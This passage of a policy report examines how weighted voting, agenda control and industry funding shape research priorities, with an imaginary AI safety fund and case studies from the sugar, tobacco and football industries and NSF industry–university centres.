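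Druschke and Nievas caution that these patterns don't strictly prove cause. The UN also does different work from the IMF, so voting rules may not explain the whole gap. But their price figures are relevant to any body that sells votes at a fixed rate. Relative to the size of their economies, a 1% share of the IMF's votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much as it costs the richest fifth. Similarly, paying a million dollars for a vote is a different sacrifice for a charity than for a frontier developer.

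### Seats and the shortlist

Members who share a board seat have less power than members with their own. Leech describes Coleman's method for measuring the difference, which multiplies a member's power within its group by the group's power in the larger body. On a nine-seat board that decides by simple majority, a member with its own seat is decisive about 27% of the time. If nine companies share one of the seats and instruct their representative by majority vote, each is decisive about 7% of the time, assuming the representative follows their instructions. Each company therefore has roughly a quarter of the power of a full seat, which is more than the ninth that an equal split would give.

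A board seat is worth more than its vote if the board also draws up the shortlist, and even the order of voting can matter. Suppose nine members must choose between three topics: how often AI agents evade monitoring, how often they deceive users, and whether they help people make biological weapons. The members divide into three groups of three:

- Three members rank monitoring first, deception second and weapons third.
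- Three rank deception first, weapons second and monitoring third.
- Three rank weapons first, monitoring second and deception third.

Monitoring beats deception, deception beats weapons, and weapons beats monitoring, each by six votes to three. If the chair holds a vote between two topics and then another between the winner and the third, the third topic always wins, so the chair can choose the result by choosing the order.

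Members who anticipate this can prevent it by voting strategically. If the chair saves weapons for last, the three members who like that topic least can vote for deception in the first round, even though they prefer monitoring. Deception then reaches the final and wins. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes a more general result from earlier theory that whoever sets the agenda is nearly a dictator if everyone votes sincerely, but has much less power if they vote strategically. That theory covered only one kind of agenda, but the article shows that under the wider range of procedures committees use, agenda setters have more influence, even over strategic voters.

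In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough to control a group's decision, though they did not yet know how wide a range of cases this covered. They studied the question partly because their flying club was about to vote on which aircraft to keep, and they had a chance to shape the agenda.

An agenda setter has another advantage when members can only accept or reject a proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation for public budgets. Suppose a fund spends $10 million a year on monitoring research and most members think $6 million would be about right. A director who wants to spend as little as possible can propose $3 million. If rejecting the proposal would leave spending at $10 million, these members will accept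 the cut, because $3 million is closer to what they want. Their votes would look like support for $3 million, even though they would prefer about $6 million.

Staff may also favour the largest funder without being told to. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) models an organisation whose staff recommend projects to member states. The staff bias their recommendations towards the most powerful state, even though their incentives differ from that state's. This is a theoretical result about governments, but the staff of a research fund also have to propose topics that their largest funders will support.

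### Quorums and amendments

The indices normally assume that everyone votes. If only six of a committee's nine members attend a meeting, as the AI Verify Foundation's quorum rule would allow, four of them can set the committee's direction. A Banzhaf calculation for the full committee would give those four only four-ninths of the power.

Their control over ordinary decisions is fragile, because the other five can turn up next time and reverse the result. Changing the rules is harder, because the same charter requires two-thirds of all nine members to approve an amendment. Of the 512 ways in which nine members can vote, 256 give a simple majority in favour but only 130 reach two-thirds. Four members can therefore block any amendment, so four developers who benefited from a narrow statement of the body's purpose could protect it indefinitely. Four universities could likewise stop five developers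 from narrowing a broad statement.

### The threat to leave

A funder that can freely withdraw its money has a kind of unwritten veto. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes formal power, such as votes and vetoes, from structural power, which comes from having attractive options elsewhere. A member can benefit from those options without using them, because the others know it could leave.

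Suppose each vote in the seven-member fund costs $1 million, so that a large payer contributes $4 million of the $16 million budget. The fund plans four projects at $4 million each, one of them on agents that evade monitoring. A large payer opposes that project, and the other members can outvote it by 12 to 4. But if the payer leaves as a result, the fund can afford only three projects. So the other members must choose between three projects including the one on monitoring and four without it. They should keep the monitoring project only if they think it is worth more than two ordinary projects.

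If they think there is only an even chance that the payer would leave, the monitoring project has to be worth more than one and a half ordinary projects. The same threat from a small payer, even one certain to leave, would raise that threshold only to one and a quarter. In each case the vote would still be 12 to 4, or 15 to 1 for the small payer, and the Banzhaf index would not reflect the pressure.

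A funder that left would also lose its say over the remaining research, and the public might ask why it left. Members with little money can use the threat of leaving too. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* points out that vetoes and exit clauses also strengthen the bargaining position of weak states. A respected university that resigned from a fund run by AI companies would take little money with it, but it might seriously damage the fund's credibility.

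Stone argues that powerful and weak states often reach an unspoken bargain in which weak states get a large share of the formal votes relative to their size, and powerful states get temporary control when an issue strongly affects them. If a safety fund worked this way, developers might lose many ordinary votes and get their way only on the few topics that could hurt them most. Anyone who tallied the votes would think the fund was balanced. There may also be no votes to tally, since Stone notes that many international organisations never vote or are almost always unanimous.

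Taking votes away from funders would not end their influence, because they could still threaten to leave. But it could make that influence riskier to use. In Stone's account, bad publicity usually stops powerful states from interfering all the time, and a company that threatened to quit over a safety study would also risk bad publicity. A company with a vote can instead oppose the study through the ordinary procedure and keep paying its dues.

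## Does industry funding change which questions get studied?

Companies have funded health research for decades, usually without a vote on anyone's research agenda, so their record gives a baseline for judging what a vote might add. If money alone already draws research towards questions that suit the sponsor, removing funders' votes at a safety fund would solve only part of the problem. If it has little effect, the case against letting funders vote has to depend on the effects of the votes themselves.

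The best-known evidence is about outcome bias, the effect of funding on a study's results. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the latest review in its series (2017), drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Agenda bias, the effect of funding on which questions get studied, is harder to measure, and fewer people have tried to measure it.

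### What 36 studies found

In a 2018 scoping review, Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero mapped the existing research on how industry sponsors influence research agendas. They searched three databases for studies published up to September 2017, checked reference lists and asked experts about missing studies. They accepted studies from any field and in any language, but excluded opinion pieces and studies that looked only at later stages of research, such as methods and results. They found 36 articles that met these criteria.

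Nineteen of these compared research topics by sponsor. They showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Medical companies fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to products and advertise, more than on whole diets, which they can't easily sell. As another example, Bero said in the talk that the National Academies recorded that research funded by the gambling industry tends to emphasise the psychology and genes of people with a gambling addiction.

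How researchers frame a question can also favour their sponsor. Akl and Khamis (2019), in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, describe a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is flawless, it may not show whether a competitor's drug works better.

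These comparisons can reveal a pattern in who funds which topics, but they cannot establish its cause because they do not show what the same researchers would have studied without the money. Some of the pattern is also unsurprising, since drug companies have little reason to fund research on vegetables.

Another seven of the 36 studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents described companies promoting research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, and spreading them through conferences and committees with outside experts. Such documents can show what a company intended and did, but researchers often get them through lawsuits or lucky finds in archives, so the documents can't show how common the behaviour is.

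In the last ten studies, researchers described their experiences. Researchers with industry funding tended to shift towards applied work with commercial uses. The researchers generally knew that sponsors could influence priorities, but they disagreed about how much say industry should have, and their views tended to differ according to whether they took its money. Some may have come to see little harm in the money after taking it, while others may have taken it because they already saw little harm, and a survey carried out at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations.

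The reviewers grouped the 36 studies by theme and did not combine them into a single estimate, so the review doesn't show how large the effect is. It may also overstate how consistent the evidence is, because people who study industry influence often already suspect it, and studies that find no difference between sponsors are less likely to be published. The review is good evidence that sponsors' topics differ from other people's, but much weaker evidence that sponsors have changed what a whole field studies.

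### Exercise and processed food

Even the first of those claims is hard to test, as food research shows. Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017), in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, examined 213 trials of nutrition treatments for obesity. Two-thirds of the trials with food industry sponsors tested changes to specific nutrients. But only 0.9% of all the trials tested a whole dietary pattern, and no group of funders paid much attention to how heavily foods were processed. Because these gaps appeared across all kinds of funders, they are hard to attribute to industry funding alone.

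The team found that too few papers disclosed food industry funding to support firm conclusions about research topics. Three of the researchers explain in *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* (Cambridge University Press) that they therefore searched the websites of ten of the world's largest food and drink companies for academic research projects. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre owned by Mars listed projects in enough detail to use.

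They found 37 projects on those lists, 33 from Coca-Cola and four from Mars. They then found 204 papers on the same subjects by the researchers who led the projects. About 41% of the papers dealt with physical activity and 11% with highly processed foods, which both companies sell. Only 2% dealt with dietary patterns. A paper could count under more than one topic.

The combined figures don't show how much the two companies differed. Of the 24 papers from Mars projects, 23 were about nutrients and one was about physical activity. Coca-Cola's projects produced the other 82 papers on physical activity, or 46% of its total of 180. Mars mostly paid for research on substances in its product that might be good for people, while Coca-Cola paid for a lot of research on a cause of obesity other than its product. An AI developer could do something similar by funding research on how criminals misuse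 AI but not on how its own agents disobey instructions.

However, the study doesn't compare this share with how much of other funders' health research dealt with physical activity, so we can't tell whether 46% is unusually high. Sixty-three of the 204 papers disclosed no funding from either company, so the companies may not have paid for some of them. The two companies also may not be typical, since Coca-Cola became more open about its research funding only after journalists criticised it.

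Research from Spain found a similar pattern. Akl and Khamis report that 70% of the articles published by health organisations with Coca-Cola funding served the company's marketing strategy by focusing on inactivity rather than sugar as a cause of obesity. This percentage has the same weakness as the 46%, because we don't know what the organisations would have published without the funding.

### The sugar industry and tooth decay

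In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research, a government agency, began planning the National Caries Program, which aimed to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. The sugar industry had no vote on the programme, but Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, traced how it tried to influence the programme's priorities. Their main source was the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the industry's research foundation. The papers included 319 documents (1,551 pages) from the foundation.

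The foundation did not dispute that sugar damages teeth. In its 1950 annual report, it gave its aim as controlling tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In the late 1960s it helped fund a laboratory working on a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up plaque. The government institute had already investigated both and found the enzyme promising in rodents, but by 1962 its scientists were suggesting that a vaccine would not be enough.

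The institute was also considering research that could hurt sugar sales. One of its scientists, Robert Stephan, had begun developing an animal test to measure how much tooth decay different foods cause. With a standard test, dentists could tell parents which snacks to avoid, and regulators would have a basis for restricting how companies advertised them. Existing research suggested that sugary foods would rank among the most harmful.

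The foundation built ties with the people planning the programme. In 1968 it chose as its president Philip Ross, who had once run the institute's research grants section. That summer it moved its headquarters from New York to Bethesda, Maryland, near the institute's parent agency. In October 1969 a nine-member steering committee at the institute met to choose research priorities. The same month, Ross convened a panel of ten experts to advise the foundation on tooth decay research, eight of whom sat on the steering committee. The only committee member not on the foundation's panel was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had identified sucrose, or table sugar, as the worst cause of one kind of cavity.

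Late in 1969 the industry's foundation sent the institute a report on tooth decay research. In 1971 the institute published its first call for research under the new programme. Kearns and colleagues compared the two documents line by line and classed each line as verbatim, paraphrased (sharing some words and the same overall meaning) or different. They found that 78% of the foundation's report had gone into the institute's call.

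That figure measures how much of the industry's report the institute used, not how much of the call came from the industry. Of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, 110 (40%) matched the report. About a third of the matching lines, or roughly 14% of the total, were verbatim. It is remarkable that a public agency took even that much from the industry whose product it was studying.

The 1971 call for research omitted the test for ranking foods. The foundation's own panel had recommended studying which carbohydrate foods cause decay, but the foundation's summary did not list this among the main approaches. The institute's committee put off the subject until a conference in March 1970, where committee member Basil Bibby reviewed 12 possible methods. Participants disagreed about which was best, but nobody argued against developing a standard test.

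The institute didn't adopt the industry's whole list, though. The call also left out adding fluoride to drinking water, which the industry's report had covered and which public health officials already considered ready for wide use. Among the topics the industry favoured, sealants and fluoride applied directly to teeth became the programme's most successful treatments, while the plaque enzyme, food additives and a substitute for table sugar all failed or did too little.

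In 1990 Bibby recalled that the institute had funded only "one or two small research grants" on which foods cause decay, compared with hundreds of generous awards for other work. Because the institute was the main funder of US dental research, no group of American scientists had enough money to study the question properly. The institute did not begin work on a standard test until 1977. In 1978 a US regulator proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause decay. Industry lobbying was a major reason the proposal failed, and the lack of a standard test was another.

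It is less certain that the sugar industry caused the gap than the 78% match makes it seem, because matching text shows that wording moved from one document to another but not who had the ideas first. In September 1969, before the foundation sent its report, the institute's scientific director told an audience at one of the foundation's own meetings that eliminating sugar was "not practical as a public health measure", and described several of the approaches that later appeared in the call. So the institute already agreed with the industry on some points. The foundation's report may also have contained some of the institute's own ideas, since eight members of the institute's committee had advised the foundation.

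Kearns and colleagues write that it is not clear why the institute considered reducing sugar consumption impractical. They also acknowledge that they could not interview the people involved and that they relied on one trade association's documents, although confectioners, drug companies and other food companies also had interests in the programme. The omission of the food test is harder to explain by shared opinion, because the test had support at the conference. But Kearns and colleagues cite no document in which anyone from the industry asked the institute to drop it.

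It took a chance discovery and a comparison of two documents, more than 40 years later, for historians to learn what had happened to the food test. If the foundation had formally voted against the test, they could have read the result in the minutes.

### Evidence against a general skew

Studies disagree about whether industry has skewed academic research as a whole, and a few well-documented cases don't prove that it has. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies that found that working with industry biases academic agendas towards private needs, and three that found no significant skew from the commercialisation of research.

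Testoni and colleagues think both sides used weak methods. The earlier studies relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, and researchers may not notice what influences their choice of topic. The studies also looked only at direct links with companies. Suppose a company funds one university, which starts studying the company's favourite topics and draws a second university into the work. A study would place the second university in the comparison group because it has taken no company money, and might find no difference between the two, although the company had influenced both.

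Testoni and colleagues analysed 95,415 papers published from 1999 to 2018 in the 30 most cited journals in health and biomedical science. They mapped which institutions wrote papers together and which terms appeared most often. Large drug companies were among the 200 most prominent institutions, and their links with other institutions on the map rose from 15 in the first decade to 32 in the second. About 15% of the most frequent terms concerned cancer and 8% heart disease, while 1% or less concerned infectious organisms.

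The map shows that drug companies are well connected, but not that they chose the topics. Testoni and colleagues did not examine who funded the papers. Six of the 30 journals specialise in cancer, and cancer and heart disease would be prominent in any sensible research agenda because they kill so many people. The near absence of infectious disease is more striking, but public funders could have neglected it too. Testoni and colleagues conclude that drug companies help set the agenda, which is plausible, but shared authorship is not enough to establish it.

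Scientists may also be moving towards commercial topics for reasons unrelated to sponsorship. A 2007 survey of academic life scientists, which followed surveys in 1985 and 1995, found that more than half had some relationship with industry. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry support of academic life science research may be dropping* (2009), such relationships seemed to be getting less common, especially direct funding. Yet interest in commercial applications seemed to be growing, even among scientists with no industry money. Company priorities may have spread indirectly, as Testoni and colleagues suggest, or something else, such as universities encouraging their staff to patent discoveries, may have increased commercial interest among scientists with and without industry funding.

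How much researchers have written about a danger is also a poor guide to its size. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) reviewed 161 articles, commentaries and letters. Most expressed serious concern about industry influence, but only a small number were research studies. The review also covers the views of scientists who disagreed with the critics. When McCambridge and Mialon sent a draft of their results to researchers on both sides, six of the seven who replied had no complaint about its fairness, but one called it "adversarial and accusatory".

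Alcohol companies have been open about some of their motives for funding research. McCambridge and Mialon quote a newspaper account of a speech in which the head of a global drinks company explained its funding for research at an Irish university. The company did not want binge drinking to lead to higher taxes on its products, and the newspaper called the funding "enlightened self-interest". A company with that motive might fund excellent research on preventing binge drinking, but it would have less reason to fund a study of whether higher taxes work.

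Comparing industry with other funders is also difficult because no funder is neutral. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a scoping review of how government involvement can jeopardise research integrity. If a government avoids questions that might embarrass it, and a company avoids questions that might cost it money, comparing their agendas won't show which is further from what the public needs.

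### Does industry money add research or replace it?

Defenders of industry funding can accept that companies choose topics out of self-interest and still argue that nobody loses. If a drinks company pays for an extra study of exercise, and every study of sugar goes ahead as before, the total amount of research increases. Even critics such as Akl and Khamis accept part of this argument, acknowledging that industry can support medical innovation and that its technology has helped scientists improve medicine.

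Some fields have little funding apart from industry money. King, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Industry-Sponsored Research Funding to Orthopaedic Surgeons in the U.S*, describe federal support for research on bones and joints as disproportionately low and volatile. They found that companies gave US orthopaedic surgeons $395.7 million for research between 2017 and 2024. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* examines the bias that sponsors can cause, but notes in its introduction that private money may be the only funding available in some areas. In such fields, turning down research on a company's question may mean doing no research at all.

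But research needs people as well as money. Suppose a company pays for two projects at a laboratory with ten scientists. If the laboratory hires two more people, its other work can continue. If it reassigns two of the ten, it loses whatever they would have studied, even though its budget has grown. Reassignment is more likely in a field where qualified people are scarce. Counting papers by sponsor can't distinguish the two cases, because the displaced studies never appear in the data.

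Company money could also replace public money. Czarnitzki reports in *Does industry sponsorship restrict the disclosure of academic research?* that industry was paying for a growing share of academic research while core public funding generally shrank. That doesn't prove one caused the other. Governments may have cut budgets for other reasons, and companies may have prevented a larger fall in research. But if a government cuts its spending because companies are willing to pay, the companies' projects partly replace the ones it would have funded.

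How much displacement matters depends on industry's share of the field. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that 13.4% of papers in leading nutrition journals in 2018 disclosed food industry involvement. Even if companies had devoted all of that research to exercise, most of the field could have carried on studying diet. In German diabetes research, by contrast, *Enhanced Health Study Discoverability* found that about 65% of the 1,319 studies in its database had a company as lead sponsor. When companies sponsor that large a share of studies, their preferences largely determine what is known in the field, unless the remaining funders deliberately fill the gaps.

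The sugar foundation put $12,000 into the vaccine and enzyme laboratory between 1967 and 1970, while the National Caries Program had $5 million of federal money for its first year. By influencing a public call for research, the foundation could affect far more money than it spent on research itself. The institute could have spent any money that followed the foundation's suggestions on something else, so the argument that industry money only adds research does not apply to this case.

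A vote in a pooled fund has the same effect. On their own, the smaller members of the imaginary safety fund could have spent their $12 million on monitoring research. Once they pooled it, the developers' votes determined how that money was spent too, so the developers' contribution did not simply add to what the others would have done. The smaller members may still have benefited, because they gained some influence over a much larger budget.

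### Choosing researchers who already agree

A company can fund researchers who already study the topics it likes, so it may not need to change anyone's mind. The scientist who ran the vaccine and enzyme laboratory had "little sympathy for those who would ban sweet things", according to a 1968 newspaper article that Kearns and colleagues quote. The scientist may have held that view long before any sugar or confectionery company offered support.

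If companies mainly select researchers in this way, the researchers can truthfully say that the money has not influenced them, and surveys would find little change in individual agendas. The field could still change, because researchers whose topics suit a sponsor could hire more staff and publish more papers, and their students might continue the same work. If ten exercise scientists and ten sugar scientists published at the same rate, and a company doubled the output of the exercise scientists, two-thirds of the papers would be about exercise, although nobody had switched topic.

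Selection can therefore make the evidence misleading in both directions. Comparing topics by sponsor exaggerates how much the money changed each researcher's choices, because many would have studied the same thing anyway. Asking researchers whether they changed their plans understates the effect on the field. The two kinds of study can disagree even when both are accurate.

*The 'snowball effect'*, a study of early-career funding from the alcohol industry, notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry funding, even for the much-studied tobacco industry. One reason may be that the subject is sensitive.

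Companies can also influence researchers whom they have not yet paid. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), Adrian Hernandez of Duke University recalled coordinating a large clinical trial as a young researcher. The drug had only mild benefits, so its sponsor lost interest in further analysis. But Hernandez still had valuable data that another company or a government agency might later pay to use, and saw a risk of unconsciously choosing questions to suit that future funder. A study comparing funded with unfunded researchers would count someone in that position as unfunded.

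Companies can also select who speaks for patients. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* describes drug companies giving priority to patient groups for conditions with commercial potential, such as cancer and diabetes. Because patient groups sometimes help set research priorities, a company could influence a public agenda by helping one group to be heard, without asking it to change its opinion.

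A stronger test of cause could compare scientists who narrowly won a company grant with similar scientists who narrowly missed one, and check whether their topics diverged afterwards. This would largely separate the effect of the money from the company's choice of people. It would still miss the effect on the rest of the field. Measuring that would require comparing similar fields before and after industry funding rose or fell in one of them. The 36 studies in the 2018 review used comparisons of topics by sponsor, document analysis, or surveys and interviews, and none of those methods can separate the effect of the money from the choice of people in this way.

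A company that influences research by choosing which work to fund still needs a researcher willing to do that work. Unlike a company with enough votes in a pooled fund, it also can't keep other funders' money away from the topics it avoids.

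## What happens when paying members choose the research projects?

Defenders of letting paying members vote on research projects argue that the votes bring in knowledge, data and money that a fund would otherwise never get.

Companies often see problems before anyone else. A developer whose agents work for millions of customers may notice that the agents start deleting files after several hours on a task, long before a professor could reproduce the failure in a laboratory. Professors also have an interest in publishing in journals, and a neat question with a clear answer is easier to publish than a messy one from a customer's work.

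Companies are also more likely to use results they asked for. A method for catching deceptive agents improves safety only once a developer installs it, and staff who voted for the project already have a reason to read the results and persuade their colleagues to use them. Members can supply things that a fund can't easily buy, such as records of how people use a product or engineers who know why an experiment failed.

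A company with no say in the projects may keep its research budget in-house, where the public sees few of the results. In the imaginary fund from the start of this report, the smaller members' $12 million alone would not have paid for even one of the four $15 million projects that went ahead.

A fund could get some of these benefits without giving companies votes. It could ask them which failures they see, and accept their data without letting them rank topics. Defenders of voting can reply that a company that only gives advice might call every problem urgent, whereas a company with a limited number of votes has to show what it cares about most. However, it may care most about its sales. The argument about money depends most on the vote itself, because it rests on the prediction that companies would pay less without one.

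### The National Science Foundation's centres

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, runs a programme built on this case. In its Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers, universities do the research and paying members choose the projects. Members can be companies, nonprofits or government agencies, according to NSF's *Joining a Center*. NSF helps pay for administration and sets the overall rules. NSF's *Program Solicitation for the Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers Program (IUCRC)* lists benefits for members that include low-cost access to knowledge and equipment and a chance to recruit students. Universities gain research money and ties with industry.

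The members of each centre form an industry advisory board, which ranks proposed projects and selects the ones to fund. Wright State University's *How Does it Work?* describes the procedure at a centre the university runs with Ohio State University. A mentor briefs the board on a proposed topic, and the board votes to accept, reject or revise it. In practice, the board has tended to decide by discussion and consensus. Revising a topic can matter as much as rejecting it, because members could change a question about how often a product fails into one about how to repair it.

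A full membership at that centre costs $50,000 a year, a price based on the cost of supporting a graduate student. Members can buy extra memberships, or fractions of them, and get extra votes. The universities cut their overhead charge from 54.5% to 10%. If the fee has to cover overheads, the cut raises the amount left for research from about $32,000 to about $45,000, so the universities are subsidising projects the members choose.

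Another centre, CITeR, studies ways to identify people by their faces, fingerprints and other features. CITeR's *Become a Member* lists a full membership at $50,000 with 50 votes, or one vote for every $1,000. The imaginary fund uses the same rule with a different price per vote.

NSF caps the votes an organisation can buy at two full memberships' worth, even if it pays for more memberships. Each centre's board sets the voting rights for its membership levels, usually in proportion to the fee.

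Suppose the imaginary fund adopted this cap and treated each $1 million as one full membership. The four developers would have two votes each instead of 12, and the twelve smaller members would hold 12 of the 20 votes, enough to fund the monitoring topic. But the developers might then pay only for the votes they could use. If each cut its contribution to $2 million, the budget would fall from $60 million to $20 million, enough for one project of the original size instead of four. The cap would help only if the monitoring project was worth more than the four it replaced, or if the developers kept contributing $12 million each.

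A large company could perhaps exceed the two-vote cap by enrolling several divisions, because NSF counts two organisations with the same parent as separate members if each has its own tax number.

The way a centre counts votes matters too. Giving each member 50 votes makes most sense if members can divide them among projects. Under that system, the smaller members of the imaginary fund could put all 12 of their votes on monitoring. To keep it out of the top four, the developers would have to give more than 12 votes to each of four other topics, but their 48 votes would only be enough for a tie. If members can vote only in favour of projects, their votes are less useful to a company that mainly wants to keep one off the agenda.

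Other rules limit members' ability to use a centre for their own purposes. Under the bylaws of CITeR (2024), most board recommendations need the support of at least half the members, and a recommendation to change the bylaws needs two-thirds. NSF's *Membership Agreement* requires both a centre's academic leaders and its board to approve the bylaws. The agreement overrides the bylaws and can't be negotiated, so a large company can't use it to get private terms. Outsiders have fewer protections. A non-member who signs a nondisclosure agreement can attend one CITeR meeting, but has no vote and no access to reports.

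Members of these centres often vote on "pre-competitive" research, a term used in CMUSIC's *Industry*, a guide from a centre at North Carolina State University. This research deals with problems that rivals share, before any of them has a product to sell. If CITeR's members voted for a better way to spot fake fingerprints, companies that sell scanners and agencies that buy them would both gain. A seller might be less keen on a study of which people its own system most often misidentifies, but a government agency that relied on the system would have a strong reason to want one. For such questions, having buyers on the board may matter more than the voting formula.

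It is hard to judge from the programme's own measures how well the centres serve anyone besides their members. Members define and monitor each centre's performance. NC State University's *Center Management Tools* lists an online form for collecting members' feedback on projects and a spreadsheet for tallying their votes. A director can use these to find out whether members are satisfied, but not whether they all preferred to avoid a research question, because a centre that avoided it would probably get better ratings.

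NSF's guidance for prospective members gives no figures on whether voting has changed results, narrowed the range of topics or limited professors' freedom. An evaluator could measure the effect on topics by comparing the proposals that boards rejected with those they accepted, and professors' work at the centres with their work elsewhere. The centres show that companies will pay to vote on university research and that universities will accept the terms, but they are much weaker evidence that the voting does no harm.

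### The Center for Indoor Air Research

The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research let companies choose research on harm from their own products. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard set it up in 1988, as evidence grew that secondhand smoke caused disease. Their stated aim was to move interest beyond "the misplaced emphasis solely on environmental tobacco smoke" (secondhand smoke), according to TobaccoTactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)*.

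Outside scientists reviewed some of the project proposals the center received, and its board of directors approved others itself. The directors were tobacco executives. When the center closed in 1999, all eight worked for tobacco companies, according to the US Department of Justice's (2003) proposed findings in its fraud case against the industry.

Barnes and Bero (1996), in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest*, compared projects whose proposals outsiders had reviewed with projects the funders chose alone. They could make this comparison because the same companies paid for both. They looked at the projects' content and quality and at how the industry used them.

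A later summary by Bero, *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, gives the figures. From 1989 to 1993 the center awarded about $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4 million to projects that the board approved. Of the peer-reviewed projects, 70% examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the board's projects concerned secondhand smoke. The divide was therefore less complete than in the talk described earlier, where Bero suggested that none of the peer-reviewed projects focused on secondhand smoke.

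Barnes and Bero found that the board's projects were more likely to support the industry's position. The industry was also more likely to use them to argue against restrictions on smoking in public places.

The executives on the board chose projects on secondhand smoke more often than the outside reviewers did, but most of these projects measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not how it affected their health. Low readings could support the industry's claim that nonsmokers inhaled too little smoke to matter.

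The industry used some of this work in policy disputes. Data from two of the board's projects appeared at hearings on a proposed federal rule for indoor air at work, and data from a third appeared at a congressional hearing on banning smoking on aircraft. Six researchers funded by the center testified at government hearings, and all their statements supported the industry. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one study funded by the center, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking.

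Even real measurements can be analysed in a way that suits a study's sponsor. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* examines a study that the industry designed to head off limits on smoking at work. Its researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which let the industry claim that exposure was low at work compared with at home. When analysed differently, the same data showed significant exposure at work.

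Barnes and Bero's comparison can't isolate the effect of letting executives choose. Nobody assigned proposals to the two routes at random, and the executives may have picked the ones that looked useful. A study of carpet fumes also can't reach a conclusion about secondhand smoke, so differing topics must explain some of the difference in conclusions. A better test would compare only the secondhand smoke projects from each route.

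The rest of the agenda was not neutral either, despite outside review. In 1992 the center removed secondhand smoke from its mission statement, and Bero describes a shift in its research away from the health effects of smoke. Even if the reviewers judged each proposal fairly, they were working for a body whose purpose the companies had set.

The center also took an interest in asthma. A 1997 draft document gave good reasons to fund research on it, including that asthma could be fatal and was increasing in inner cities. But *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, which draws on industry documents, concludes that the center used such research to play down the effects of smoke. Philip Morris had already been blaming children's breathing problems on damp homes, infections and gas cooking.

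After a legal settlement closed the center, Philip Morris started a similar programme in 2000. Outside scientists reviewed the proposals, but an anonymous committee inside the company also reviewed them and could approve them.

### Other votes by tobacco companies

An older industry body, the Council for Tobacco Research, also had two routes for funding research. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (*Science*, 1996) reported that the council had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers since 1954. A board of prominent scientists reviewed most applications, and its members insisted that the tobacco companies never interfered. One member said the board compared well with any review panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

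The board's members may well have been right, but most of the grants had little obvious connection to the health effects of smoking. Many funded work on basic questions, such as how cells control their genes. Tobacco companies and their lawyers separately chose 139 "special projects", which cost about $18 million between 1966 and 1991. A federal judge who reviewed documents about these projects described them as "directly relevant to the hazards of smoking".

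The researchers who took the council's money had a reasonable defence. Federal grants were scarce, especially for young scientists, and one recipient asked why taxpayers should pay for the work if tobacco companies would. Independent reviewers also approved some research that the companies disliked. In 1979 the epidemiologist Gary Friedman published a council-funded study that found more heart disease in smokers than in nonsmokers. The council couldn't prevent the result, but it issued a press release denying that the study had suggested cause and effect.

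The Department of Justice also described how tobacco companies voted on research in the 1970s. In 1974 they set up a committee to review industry-funded research. Lawyers and the council's scientific director took part, but only company representatives could vote. A successor committee approved $45,000 for a survey comparing people's annoyance at smoking with other daily irritations, which its members thought might be persuasive in regulatory proceedings. It rejected a Duke University proposal about a study that had found more lung cancer in the tobacco-growing areas of North Carolina.

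These are the government's allegations, not a court's findings. The committee may have had scientific doubts about the Duke proposal, but it's harder to find a scientific reason for the survey.

### The football league's gift

The US National Football League (NFL) had no vote on the research it agreed to fund. In 2012 it pledged $30 million to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for brain research, through a foundation that raises money for the agency. Doctors had linked repeated blows to the head with chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease.

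NIH chose Robert Stern of Boston University to lead a large study of football and brain disease. Stern had criticised the NFL's handling of concussions, and in December 2015 ESPN reported that the league had refused to pay for the study. Four Democratic members of Congress then asked whether the league had "veto power" over NIH's choice of projects, according to the Office of Rep. Diana DeGette's *Congressional reps* (2016).

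In May 2016, Democrats on a House of Representatives committee, led by Frank Pallone, published the findings of an investigation, and the league's own website covered them in *House Report*. Pallone concluded that the league had improperly tried to influence the review of the grant, although its agreement with NIH gave it no say in the selection. In his view, the league had used an unrestricted gift as leverage to steer money away from a critic. The investigation also found that NIH's foundation had failed to act as an intermediary between the league and the agency.

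The league rejected these findings. Its spokesman, Brian McCarthy, said the league had raised its concerns about the nature of the study and possible conflicts of interest through the appropriate channels. He said NIH and its foundation had made the funding decision. He also objected that the investigators had made allegations against doctors on the league's medical committee without speaking to them.

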